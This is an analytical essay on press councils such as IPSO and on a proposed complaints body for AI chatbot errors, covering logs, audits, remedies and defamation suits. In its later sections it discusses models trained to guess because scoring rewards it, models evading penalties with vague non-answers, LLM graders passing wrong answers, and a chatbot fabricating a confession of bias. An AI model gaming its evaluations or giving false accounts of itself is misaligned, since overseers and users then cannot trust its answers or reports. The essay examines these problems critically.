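The last steps are different in Ireland, where an ombudsman decides first and a publisher can then appeal to the council on substance as well as procedure. The Irish Independent did so in May 2026, according to the Press Council of Ireland's *Appeal No. 2474/2026* (2026).

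A committee decision at IPSO takes three to six months, according to its *Complaints FAQs*. IPSO can't force a paper to apologise, and its complaints process doesn't award compensation. It relies on embarrassment, since editors dislike having to publicise their mistakes to staff, readers and competitors. If press councils reduce errors, it is presumably through this embarrassment.

### The family nobody could find

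On 25 May 2025 Telegraph.co.uk published an article about a couple who earned £345,000 a year but could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist, found no trace of them online and discovered that the photographs of the family were stock images from 2012 and 2014. He also doubted that such a couple would have baulked at paying their gardener £245 a year instead of £230. Several people complained to IPSO, which chose Fraser as the lead complainant.

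The Telegraph removed the article after seven hours, before it knew of his complaint. It apologised on 18 June, 24 days after publication. It conceded that the photographs did not show the family and that it had been unable to verify the details, but denied that AI had created the story. When IPSO asked how the article came to be published, the paper declined to explain, saying that its internal investigation was confidential and that it had already apologised.

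Tobitt's trade magazine article, *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published*, gives some of the explanation that the Telegraph would not give its regulator. A real journalist had written the story from a telephone interview arranged by a public relations agent for a financial planning firm. The man on the phone appears to have given the journalist a false name.

In *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), IPSO's committee counted the Telegraph's lack of an explanation against it. The committee expects publishers to show what they did to avoid inaccuracy, and the Telegraph had produced no evidence of adequate checks. The committee therefore found a serious failure to take care, although it could identify only two definite errors, the photographs and the gardener's pay. This rule of evidence seems right to me, because otherwise a publisher could escape a finding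 by refusing to answer.

The apology did not satisfy the duty to correct either, because it left out what was wrong with the rest of the article, which the Telegraph did not know. The committee ordered the paper to publish the adjudication as a separate article, with a link in the top half of its homepage for 24 hours and another from the apology.

IPSO concluded the case on 12 February 2026, nearly nine months after receiving Fraser's complaint, and published the ruling on 2 March. By then the Telegraph had long since removed the article and had told IPSO about training sessions for the section responsible. The ruling didn't cause those steps, though the prospect of one may have encouraged them. It did start a wider discussion. Within days, professional bodies for journalists and public relations staff called on their members to verify more carefully, as CIPR's *Professional bodies join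 forces to call for renewed commitment to accuracy* (2026) reports. But without an account of what went wrong, outsiders can't judge whether the Telegraph's new procedures would catch another caller using a false name.

### Whether press councils reduce errors

Researchers studying press councils have mostly asked people for their opinions. No published study seems to have measured error rates before and after newspapers joined a council, or compared members with similar papers outside one, so whether councils reduce errors is untested.

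*How effective is media self-regulation?* (Lönnendonker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2015) reports an online survey of 1,762 journalists in 14 countries, including Jordan and Tunisia. The survey asked how much press councils, ethics codes, ombudsmen and newer tools such as newsroom blogs affected professional standards. According to the project's report to its European funders (CORDIS, *Final Report Summary*), journalists in almost every country thought their own newsroom's guidelines and media law had the most influence, and rated press councils considerably lower.

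Finland and Switzerland were exceptions. Journalists there thought highly of their councils and criticised one another more often. The researchers suggest that naming and shaming works better in a small profession. Finland had about 8,000 journalists and Switzerland 9,000, compared with 50,000 to 70,000 in countries such as Germany and Britain.

Journalists whose supervisors would call them in when a reader challenged their work also gave outside bodies more credit. This may be because a ruling matters mainly when an editor acts on it. Or journalists in strict newsrooms may think better of every kind of accountability.

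These ratings could underestimate councils as easily as overestimate them. If a newsroom copies its guidelines from the council's code, its journalists may credit the guidelines rather than the council. The survey also predates IPSO, so the British answers concern its predecessor, the Press Complaints Commission.

Interviews in countries where press councils are well known are more positive about them. *Submission of evidence to the press regulator IMPRESS* (Steel, Conboy and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in countries including Finland, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands. A Finnish journalist compared the national code to a backbone, useful for decisions such as whether to publish a name. An interviewee from the Dutch council said its rulings prompted debates inside newsrooms. Several journalists thought a well-known regulator increased public trust in the press.

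However, trust is not the same as accuracy, and the Dutch interviewee was assessing their own organisation. Steel's team also chose countries that rank highly for press freedom, so they could not compare them with badly performing ones.

*Get on TRACK* collects the views of 144 experts and others with an interest in media councils across 18 European countries. Koene, who wrote the report, is secretary of the Dutch council and makes clear that it is not a scientific study. Respondents generally valued the councils, but almost all named low public awareness as one of the biggest problems. Many also thought councils without binding sanctions looked like "toothless tigers".

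In the newspaper audits, sources reported factual errors in a larger share of stories in Switzerland, which has a respected press council, than in the United States, which has no national one. This is very weak evidence that councils fail, because the two countries' papers differ in many other ways, as do the sources who replied. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a respected council is enough to keep errors rare.

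A better test was possible when France founded its council in 2019. Researchers could have audited several French papers before and after, along with papers in a neighbouring country where nothing had changed. A similar study could measure the effect of a single ruling. After IPSO upheld a complaint about a paper's wrong migration figures, for instance, an auditor could check whether the paper's later migration stories improved more than its rivals' did. In October 2026 the Press Recognition Panel, which assesses British press regulators, was still collecting evidence on how effective they are (*PRP launches Call for Information*, 2026).

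### One percent or 68 percent

The Press Recognition Panel, created under a royal charter, published a harsh review of IPSO in May 2026. *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* notes that IPSO upheld fewer than 1 percent of the complaints it recorded in each of the last three years. IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, the procedure for the worst failures. In its annual report, IPSO said that 68 percent of its investigations in 2025 ended favourably for the complainant.

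Both figures are correct. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* gives the numbers behind them. IPSO received 6,534 complaints and enquiries and recorded 555 as investigated. Of those 555, it upheld 53 and rejected 62, while 193 ended in a settlement and complainants dropped 56. The remaining 191 were "not lead", meaning IPSO was already investigating someone else's complaint about the same matter.

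| What counts as success | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 53 upheld | 6,534 complaints and enquiries received | 0.8% |
| 53 upheld | 555 recorded as investigated | 9.5% |
| 53 upheld | 364 investigated, without the "not lead" cases | 15% |
| 53 upheld | 115 on which the committee ruled | 46% |
| 53 upheld and 193 settled | 364 investigated, without the "not lead" cases | 68% |
| 53 upheld and 193 settled | 6,534 complaints and enquiries received | 3.8% |

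The 0.8 percent figure may make IPSO look worse than it is, partly because of how it handles duplicates. If 100 people correctly report the same error and IPSO upholds the lead complaint, only 1 percent of the complaints count as upheld. Organised campaigns have a similar effect. The Spectator attracted 469 complaints about seven articles.

IPSO's defenders can also say that it has no power over most of the complaints it receives. *IPSO Annual Report*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, puts 5,729 of them outside its remit. But the article also reports that IPSO rejected 1,320 complaints about express.co.uk and 463 about The Spectator that were within its remit. These 1,783 must be among the 5,729, so the figures can't all be right. (An AI assistant drafted the article before a person edited it.) IPSO's *What happens when you make a complaint?* distinguishes complaints about papers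 that aren't members from complaints that concern a member but describe no possible breach. Only rejections of the second kind depend on IPSO's judgment of the article complained about.

The 68 percent has the opposite fault, because it leaves out everyone IPSO turned away before investigating. It also counts every settlement as a good result. Sparkes and Chivers (2026) argue in *Untrusted and unaccountable* that many complainants accept a token remedy because the process has worn them out, and that almost a thousand gave up altogether. They write for Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, and the Press Recognition Panel wants publishers to join regulators it has approved. None of these bodies, including IPSO, is a neutral judge of IPSO's record.

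Reviewing rejected complaints would do more to settle the dispute than calculating another percentage. According to Sparkes and Chivers, IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage. An independent panel could read 400 of them at random and decide how many described a real breach. If 5 percent did, that would suggest IPSO had wrongly dismissed about 190 complaints, more than three times as many as it upheld. If almost none did, the critics would have to drop much of their case. Nobody seems to have published such a review.

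Individual cases can show where the process is slow, but not how often it fails. In *Climate misinformation and press regulation*, Goodall describes complaining about fifteen alleged errors in a Daily Mail article on wind power. Almost a year later, IPSO ordered the newspaper to amend one sentence. This is Goodall's own account, published by Hacked Off, and IPSO may have had good reasons for rejecting the other fourteen points.

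None of these figures measures how accurate newspapers are. Complaints fell from 38,658 in 2022 to 8,045 in 2023, but that doesn't mean the press became almost five times as accurate. Even the count of breaches depends on which date is used. IPSO's report lists six for the Express in 2025, based on when staff entered each complaint into the computer system. Press Gazette counted twelve, based on when each ruling was published.

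The figures do suggest that editors have little reason to fear a ruling about any particular error. Suppose IPSO's members publish half a million stories a year and only one in ten contains a factual error. Even if all 53 upheld complaints concerned accuracy, IPSO would have ruled against about one in every 940 faulty stories. The Telegraph had the most breaches in 2025, with twelve, and received no fine. British journalists were the strongest supporters of more sanctions in the 14-country survey. Larger penalties might make papers more careful, but this is untested too.

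### Who could complain about an AI answer

There seems to be no press council for AI answer systems, and no detailed public plan for one. Existing bodies handle some complaints about AI errors. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that IPSO accepts complaints about AI-written text in its members' publications because the publisher is always responsible for it. A passenger could complain to IPSO if a member newspaper used AI to write that the bus still costs $2.00, but not if a chatbot made the same error. Data protection authorities hear complaints that statements about people are false, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT, but she couldn't complain to them about a bus fare because it isn't personal data.

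A new body could borrow IPSO's rule that anyone may complain about a general point of fact. If a chatbot told a passenger the wrong fare, the passenger could complain, and so could the transit agency if its drivers kept meeting people who had brought too little money. The agency would not need to have seen the original answer, because it could ask the chatbot the same question or tell the body roughly when and where passengers had been told the wrong fare.

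False statements about a person need more care. Someone in Holmen's position may learn from a friend that a chatbot has called him a murderer. He should be able to complain, but he has no right to read the rest of his friend's conversation. The body's staff could examine the relevant part in confidence and tell him what they found. If a stranger complained on his behalf, the body should ask him before investigating, since doing so might spread the accusation.

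A screenshot isn't enough evidence for a complaint. People can forge one, insist on a false claim until the chatbot agrees, or ask for a false statement and crop out the request. The body needs to see the exchange that led to the answer.

### What the company would have to keep

A press council can read the article again, but an AI answer may exist only in the company's logs and on one person's phone. Asking the question again doesn't replace the log, because an occasional error may not reappear when an investigator looks for it. The company would have to keep a record of each answer from the start:

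| Record | What it would show in the bus-fare case |
|---|---|
| The conversation, exactly as the passenger saw it | Whether the chatbot gave $2.00, and what she had asked |
| Date, time and approximate location used | Whether the new fare was in force, and in which city |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | Whether a later update has already changed the system |
| Search queries and copies of the pages used | Whether the model misread the price list or never opened it |
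| Verdicts of any automated checker | Whether the system released a statement it had marked as doubtful |

IPSO's four-month limit is a reasonable starting point for keeping these records, with longer storage for any answer under investigation. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. At a million answers a day and 50 kilobytes per record, four months of logs would take about 6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The copied web pages would need more space, but the company could store each version of a page only once.

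Privacy is a better objection. Conversations with chatbots can be far more intimate than a newspaper article, so the company should still delete them when users ask. A person who has deleted a conversation could complain using their own saved copy, or the body could test whether the error still occurs. Access to the records also needs strict limits, or they could be used to monitor what people ask.

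The company may refuse to release its instructions or search methods because they are trade secrets. IPSO's committee uses only evidence that both sides have seen. That rule is fair, but it would let a company keep important material out of the case. The AI body could let its own technical staff inspect the material and give the complainant a summary. If the company still refused, or had not kept the log, the body could follow the Fraser ruling and count the missing evidence against it.

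### Looking for errors without a complaint

IPSO can examine a publisher's standards without waiting for a complaint. But Sparkes and Chivers point out that the publisher's failures must be serious and systemic, and IPSO has never decided that any were. An AI body would need a much lower threshold, because so few wrong answers would lead to a complaint.

The outside body should have the power to draw random answers from the logs for an independent audit of the kind described earlier, and to follow up a complaint by searching for the same error in other answers. After the passenger's complaint, for example, it could have the company pull 200 random answers about the city's bus fares. If 100 gave the old fare, the problem would be widespread. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 1.5 percent, and the body could treat the passenger's answer as a rare error.

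Following up also matters when one false claim spreads between publishers or products. In January 2025 the Telegraph wrongly claimed on its front page that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. A Telegraph comment piece and the Daily Mail's website repeated the claim, and IPSO upheld a separate complaint about each. An AI body that found one chatbot giving the old bus fare could ask the others the same question that afternoon.

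### What the body could order

Newspaper remedies depend on a page where readers will look. A notice on a chatbot's home screen about one city's bus fare would reach millions of people who never take that bus, and might still miss the passenger who was given the wrong fare. The body should be able to order four remedies that are more useful: a repair that passes repeated tests, a notice to the people who received the wrong answer, an entry in the company's public correction record, and a warning or block on the subject until the repair works. It could reserve fines for companies that ignore an order or let the same error return.

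The outside body should not close a case just because the company has settled with the complainant. Under IPSO's procedure, a paper that prints a correction has usually done what it can for its other readers too. But an AI company could apologise to the passenger and give her a free month's subscription without correcting the $2.00 for everyone else. For the same reason, the body should continue when a complainant gives up, as long as it has enough evidence, whereas IPSO records such cases as "not pursued" and stops.

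Speed matters more for complaints about chatbots than for those about most newspaper articles, because a chatbot may repeat its error every day. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave 300 passengers the wrong fare in 20 days. At that rate, nearly 4,000 people would have received the wrong fare in the 262 days IPSO took to decide Fraser's complaint. Where an official record settles the matter, the body could give the company a week to correct the answer or show why the record is wrong. It could take longer over questions that need judgment, such as whether an answer misrepresents a scientific dispute.

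None of this works if companies can stay out, as several British newspapers have stayed out of IPSO. Government departments could refuse to buy chatbots from companies that hadn't joined, but that would put no pressure on companies that sell only to the public. A law could make membership compulsory and guarantee access to the logs. Journalists in the 14-country survey widely agreed that formal regulation is open to political abuse, and the danger is at least as great when a body rules on what chatbots tell millions of voters. Such a law should therefore give ministers no role in appointing the panel or in its decisions.

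The industry should not control the panel either. One criticism in Koene's report is that a council made up only of journalists is like a butcher inspecting his own meat. People who have built these systems would be useful advisers because they know which of a company's explanations are plausible, but people from outside the industry should have most of the votes.

### Complaints written by machines

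In May 2026 IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints in less than two weeks about coverage of Misan Harriman, the chair of London's Southbank Centre, almost four times as many as it received in all of 2025. They came through the platform Newscord, which writes a detailed complaint when a user clicks a button. *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that IPSO often received several differently worded complaints that appeared to come from the same person. Some people objected that they had not agreed to share their details with IPSO. IPSO asked Britain's data protection regulator for advice, and handled Harriman's own complaints in the usual way.

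Reading all the complaints, at five minutes each, would take one person more than a year. A body that hears complaints about AI would be even easier to flood, since anyone able to generate thousands of complaints can also generate thousands of conversations to complain about. A company might do this to damage a competitor.

Banning AI-written complaints would be a mistake. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* notes that AI tools can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. IPSO allows people to use them, but Wong's *Use of AI by IPSO complainants* describes complaints that cited clauses the code does not contain, repeated themselves, or left out the person's actual concern. Wong advises people to check the text before sending it.

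A short form would avoid much of this. A button beside each answer could open the form with the log already attached, and the user would only have to say which statement is wrong and how they know. The body would then email the complainant a copy and start work once they had confirmed it. Confirmation would deal with cases where people didn't know what a platform had sent in their name, but it would not stop someone with many fake email addresses.

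To withstand those, the body should group complaints by the error they allege and investigate each error once. Software can do the first sorting, but a person should check the groups. Sparkes and Chivers object that IPSO's lead complaint isn't always the strongest, and that the others may cover further breaches. The body could meet that objection by listing every separate error in a group before choosing the lead complaint.

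The body should then decide what to investigate first by how much harm the error could do and how many people it reached, as recorded in the logs. One complaint about a wrong medical dose would come before 8,000 about a politician's job title. The annual report should count errors in the same way, giving the number reported, confirmed and repaired. It should list separately the complaints the body rejected as outside its remit and those it rejected because the answer was correct.

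## Deciding who answers for a falsehood

A reporter who gets a bus fare wrong has a byline on the story, so the transit agency knows whom to call, and an editor may remember the mistake when a better job opens up. Consequences like these are much of the reason newsroom checks work. An AI answer system has no career, so the consequences have to fall on the company that runs it or affect the model through training.

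### What a journalist has to lose

Journalists can lose their jobs over a falsehood. The German magazine Die Aktuelle fired its editor-in-chief for publishing an AI-generated "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher without telling readers it was invented. Honest mistakes usually bring far milder penalties, and because newspapers correct so few of their errors, a reporter can expect most mistakes to have no consequences.

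Sanctions also depend on someone reporting the offence. Juan Moreno exposed Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel even though the head of the desk had warned Moreno that he might destroy himself. Automated checkers face no such risk and will flag the same error repeatedly. But if a manager ignores the flags, only a person will take the problem to someone more senior, so an AI company needs to protect employees who do.

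Defamation law adds a financial threat, because someone whose reputation suffers from a false statement can sue the publisher. In the United States, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. For a private person, negligence can be enough. A newspaper therefore has good reason to show a lawyer an accusation of fraud before printing it, but no such reason to check a bus fare, because a wrong fare damages nobody's reputation.

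### Whether fear of exposure improves accuracy

The best-known test of this idea, *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015), studied 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner. In the months before the 2012 election, the researchers sent three letters each to a random third of the legislators. The letters warned that a bad rating could hurt a politician's reputation and chances of re-election, and gave examples of statements that PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire". Another third got letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the rest got no letters.

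By election day, PolitiFact or a news report had questioned the accuracy of 5 of the warned legislators (1.3 percent) and 22 of the others (2.8 percent). The rate among warned legislators was about half that of the others, but the difference is based on very few people. If the warnings had made no difference, about 11 of the warned legislators would have had their accuracy questioned. The probability of such a gap arising by luck was just under 7 percent in a simple statistical test and about 3 percent in the main analysis. Both figures count only gaps in the direction the researchers expected.

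The warned legislators got about as much news coverage as the others, so they had probably not spoken less in public. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the legislators may have made fewer claims specific enough to check. A later study used a similar warning and examined legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. It found limited evidence of any effect, according to a University of Macau seminar abstract (2023).

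*The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) found that fact-checks on abortion lowered people's opinion of political figures who had spread misinformation.

An Italian experiment tested fact-checks instead of warnings. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, the researchers randomly picked one politician who had said something false the week before. The fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica then published a check of one of that politician's false statements and tagged the politician on Twitter.

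After being fact-checked, the ten politicians made fewer false statements, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some improvement was likely anyway, because anyone picked after a bad week will tend to have a better one next. Politicians who were eligible for the draw but were not drawn also improved, though by less than half as much. The fact-checked politicians did not make more true statements than before, but said less overall, and more of what they said was too vague to check.

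These experiments are only indirect evidence about journalists. A politician may exaggerate a figure deliberately and stop after getting caught, but a reporter usually doesn't know that a figure is wrong. Fear can help the reporter only by prompting them to check the council's resolution again. Politicians facing an election also have more to lose from one bad headline than a reporter has from one correction. And the American study counted public criticism, which is only a rough measure of errors. Fear may also make a newspaper less accurate over time, if reporters hide their mistakes to avoid a correction.

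Professional pride may motivate journalists as much as fear of exposure. In a 2014 experiment on journalists, reported in *Why do journalists fact-check?* (Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, 2016), messages about the high status and journalistic values of fact-checking led to more fact-checking coverage, while messages about audience demand were somewhat less effective. The experiment measured how often journalists fact-checked politicians, so it doesn't show that their own stories became more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested whether the threat of exposure reduces errors in a newsroom.

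### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

Although a language model can't worry about its reputation, its developers can reduce its false answers by penalizing them in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests reward guessing instead.

Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Many facts in that text follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, for example, and the text may mention it only once. They show mathematically that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

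Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose a chatbot has a 30 percent chance of guessing the bus fare correctly. A guess earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than it would get for admitting ignorance, so a developer who wants a high score will end up with a model that guesses.

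Suppose two chatbots take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer the same 60. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right.

| Marking scheme | Score of the chatbot that admits ignorance | Score of the chatbot that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points off for each wrong answer | 60 | −20 |

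Kalai's team propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 75 percent confident gains nothing on average from answering, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. It should answer if it is more confident than that and say that it doesn't know if it is less confident.

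Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know." OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published an example alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

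Some later tests penalise guessing. In one that the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, each wrong answer cancels out a right one and an admission of ignorance scores zero. Only three of the models in the first round scored above zero. Those models are now old, but the result shows how much penalising wrong answers can change a leaderboard. Not all developers had been moving towards caution, since by November 2025 the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining questions altogether.

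A penalty for wrong answers has little effect on errors that a model makes with high confidence. Suppose a chatbot has learned from old travel guides that the fare is $2.00 and is 95 percent confident. At a threshold of 90 percent, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining to answer scores 0. The expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so answering still looks worthwhile. The chatbot would need a current price list to get the fare right.

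The grader also has to recognise wrong answers. Companies often use another language model as the grader, and it may mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Suppose it does so for 40 percent of wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points, a wrong answer loses only 1.4 points on average (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1), so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 58 percent sure, instead of 75 percent. Newspapers have a similar problem, since a severe penalty for errors has little effect when hardly anyone reports them.

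A model might also learn to do what the Italian politicians did, avoiding the penalty with a true but useless reply, such as that bus fares vary and may have changed. Graders should count such replies as refusals, and auditors should report how common they are.

### What the company gains from an answer

Developers decide how heavily to penalise wrong answers in training, so what a model learns to do depends on the company's incentives. A company that loses customers whenever its chatbot says "I don't know" has a reason to keep the penalty low. So does a company that wants a high place on a leaderboard that rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored, instead of adding more specialised tests for false answers. This would help, but companies can change the scoring in their own training without waiting for the tests to change.

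Kalai's team think penalties should ideally reflect the harm an error would do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the situation. But a few broad categories would be manageable. A company could require its chatbot to have 95 percent confidence in answers about medical doses and voting deadlines, 75 percent for prices and timetables, and 50 percent for film trivia. An auditor could then ask questions from each category and check whether the chatbot's answers were right as often as promised.

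Fines and lawsuits against the company make the chatbot more accurate only if managers respond by changing it, and the model can be retrained without consequences for any manager. Newspapers make a named editor responsible for the text, so the person who faces the consequences can also change what is printed. No editor could answer for each of a million chatbot replies a day, but a named executive could answer for the error rate, the confidence thresholds and the decision to release a new version. People would then know whom to ask if, for example, the error rate for voting deadlines doubled after an update.

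### Swapping a label for a responsible editor

European law already gives publishers an incentive to take responsibility for AI text. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher that accepts full responsibility for an AI article must therefore still label it if nobody has read it.

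The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be or what proof the publisher needs. Under the European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, publishers who use the exemption would record who was responsible, when that person approved the text and which version, and what staff and procedures the publisher had for the review.

Those records would show that somebody approved the article, but not that they opened any of the sources. McClatchy's reporters reviewed the AI version of their own story and still missed a serious error, yet the records of their review could have been complete. A better record would resemble a page proof at Der Spiegel, where each statement is marked as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, with the source noted beside it. Software could produce most of this record while the editor worked.

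Without such proof, the exemption could leave readers worse off, because they would lose the warning label and gain only a careless approval. But a label doesn't correct errors, and a publisher that has put its name to a text has some reason to check it. The exemption seems reasonable to me if regulators occasionally ask to see the proof.

Article 50(4) probably doesn't cover the chatbot's answer to the passenger about the bus fare, because the company sent it to one person and did not publish it. Another part of Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but neither rule requires anyone to check the fare.

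### Defamation claims over AI answers

People and companies have begun to sue over false AI answers about them. By 2025, they had filed at least six such lawsuits in the United States in two years, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

OpenAI won one of the first defamation suits over a chatbot's output. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer wrongly described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement in the case. The journalist soon realised that this was wrong and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Walters. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed.

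Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it can show harm. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its damages for the previous year at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had acted too late and sent the case back to state court, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling did not address the merits of Wolf River's claim.

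The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has also sued Google. His complaint lists 22 false statements by Google's AI tools, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Delaware courts let a claim proceed if it could conceivably succeed, and Google had assumed for its motion that an AI answer can be defamatory. The ruling therefore lets Starbuck look for evidence but does not decide whether Google is liable.

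Actual malice is the hardest thing for a public figure to prove here, since a model doesn't know its statements are false in the way a reporter might. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out that the legal question is what the company knew. Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in December 2023, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Four of the 22 statements, dated between 15 and 27 August, repeat the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. If the letters mentioned this claim, it will be hard for Google to say it didn't know. The judge had not seen the letters when she ruled.

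Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. According to his complaint, it produced output admitting that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams would not rule out, before any evidence had been gathered, that the system could examine its own programming. Google replies that Starbuck can't call the chatbot a habitual fabricator and also rely on its confession. This objection is strong because a model can make up a precise number of users as easily as a conviction. Google's logs would be far better evidence of which users saw which statements.

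Section 230 may also fail as a defence. This American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the law professor Eugene Volokh and a colleague argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that it does not protect a company's own AI-generated text.

A Munich court has gone further than the American ones. On 28 May 2026 it held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The summaries had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams, as UTS (2026) explains. The publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search in February still produced much the same claims, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation a first*.

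Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument because the summary made sense on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

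The Georgia and Munich courts took different views of warnings, but they were also considering different readers. Walters's case involved one journalist who had the original lawsuit and knew ChatGPT's limits. Google's summaries reach anyone who searches for a company's name. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't tell a reader which statement is wrong. The Munich court's view fits better with how most people behave, since few chatbot users say they click through to links.

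Defamation law can push companies to fix false accusations, but it could also encourage them to avoid looking for errors, since a company that never reads complaints can more easily deny knowing that a statement was false. Regulators could counter this by requiring companies to log and answer complaints. Even then, defamation suits would not help the 300 passengers who were given the wrong bus fare, because the error did not defame them.

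### Understanding the mistake

Punishing someone for an error does not explain how it happened. Mike Ananny, a communication scholar, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a free press must be able to find its own mistakes, understand them and change the practices that cause them. Newsrooms therefore need to understand their tools well enough to reshape or reject them. Ananny thinks generative AI threatens this ability because much of what shapes its output is hidden in datasets and models owned by technology companies.

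When a newspaper's AI tool turns a politician's views into a false quotation, as happened at the New York Times, the paper can correct the article and tell reporters to check quotations. But if another company runs the tool, the paper can't inspect the model to learn why it presented a summary as a quotation, or stop the next version from doing it again. The largest papers can build some tools of their own, but few small ones can afford to.

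Ananny also worries that models trained on decades of journalism will reproduce its errors. Newspapers corrected so few of their mistakes that the archives must contain many. Ananny concedes that any one old error is unlikely to reappear, because a model learns from many sources. An error is more likely to reappear if it concerns an obscure person or event that only one story described.

Ananny cites research showing that newsrooms often treat an error as one person's misconduct, which protects the organisation from wider criticism. The Times' note about the false quotation fits this pattern, since it faulted only the reporter. Firing a reporter can make it look as if the paper has dealt with the problem when the same weak checks remain.

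An AI system has an advantage here because it can record far more of its work than a newsroom does. A reporter may not remember months later where the 50 percent came from, and Relotius said he had lost his notes. A chatbot's log can contain every search, every page opened and the exact model version.

Engineers can also rerun the process with one thing changed. Suppose they ask a chatbot about the bus fare 1,000 times under the original conditions, and it gives the old fare 300 times. They then remove an outdated travel guide from the search results and ask another 1,000 times, and it gives the old fare only 10 times. This is strong evidence that the guide caused most of the errors. An editor can't run the same test on a reporter who relied on a faulty press release, because the reporter can't cover the same event again under the original conditions.

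The log is less helpful when the cause lies in the model's training, since there may be no single page to remove. It also doesn't show why the model used the travel guide instead of the official price list. A reporter can say that the deadline was close and the agency's press office was shut. The model can produce an explanation too, but it may be no more reliable than the chatbot's confession to Starbuck. Many repairs don't require an explanation, because engineers can fix the fare once they know which page it came from.

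The reply to Ananny therefore works well for the AI company, which has the logs and can run the tests, but badly for a newspaper that only pays for access. Such a paper could insist on a contract that gives it the logs, advance notice of new model versions and the right to rerun old requests for several months. A small paper has little bargaining power, but several could negotiate together. In the meantime, each can save every prompt, source document and AI draft without anyone's permission. With those records, the Times would have seen within minutes that its quotation was a summary.
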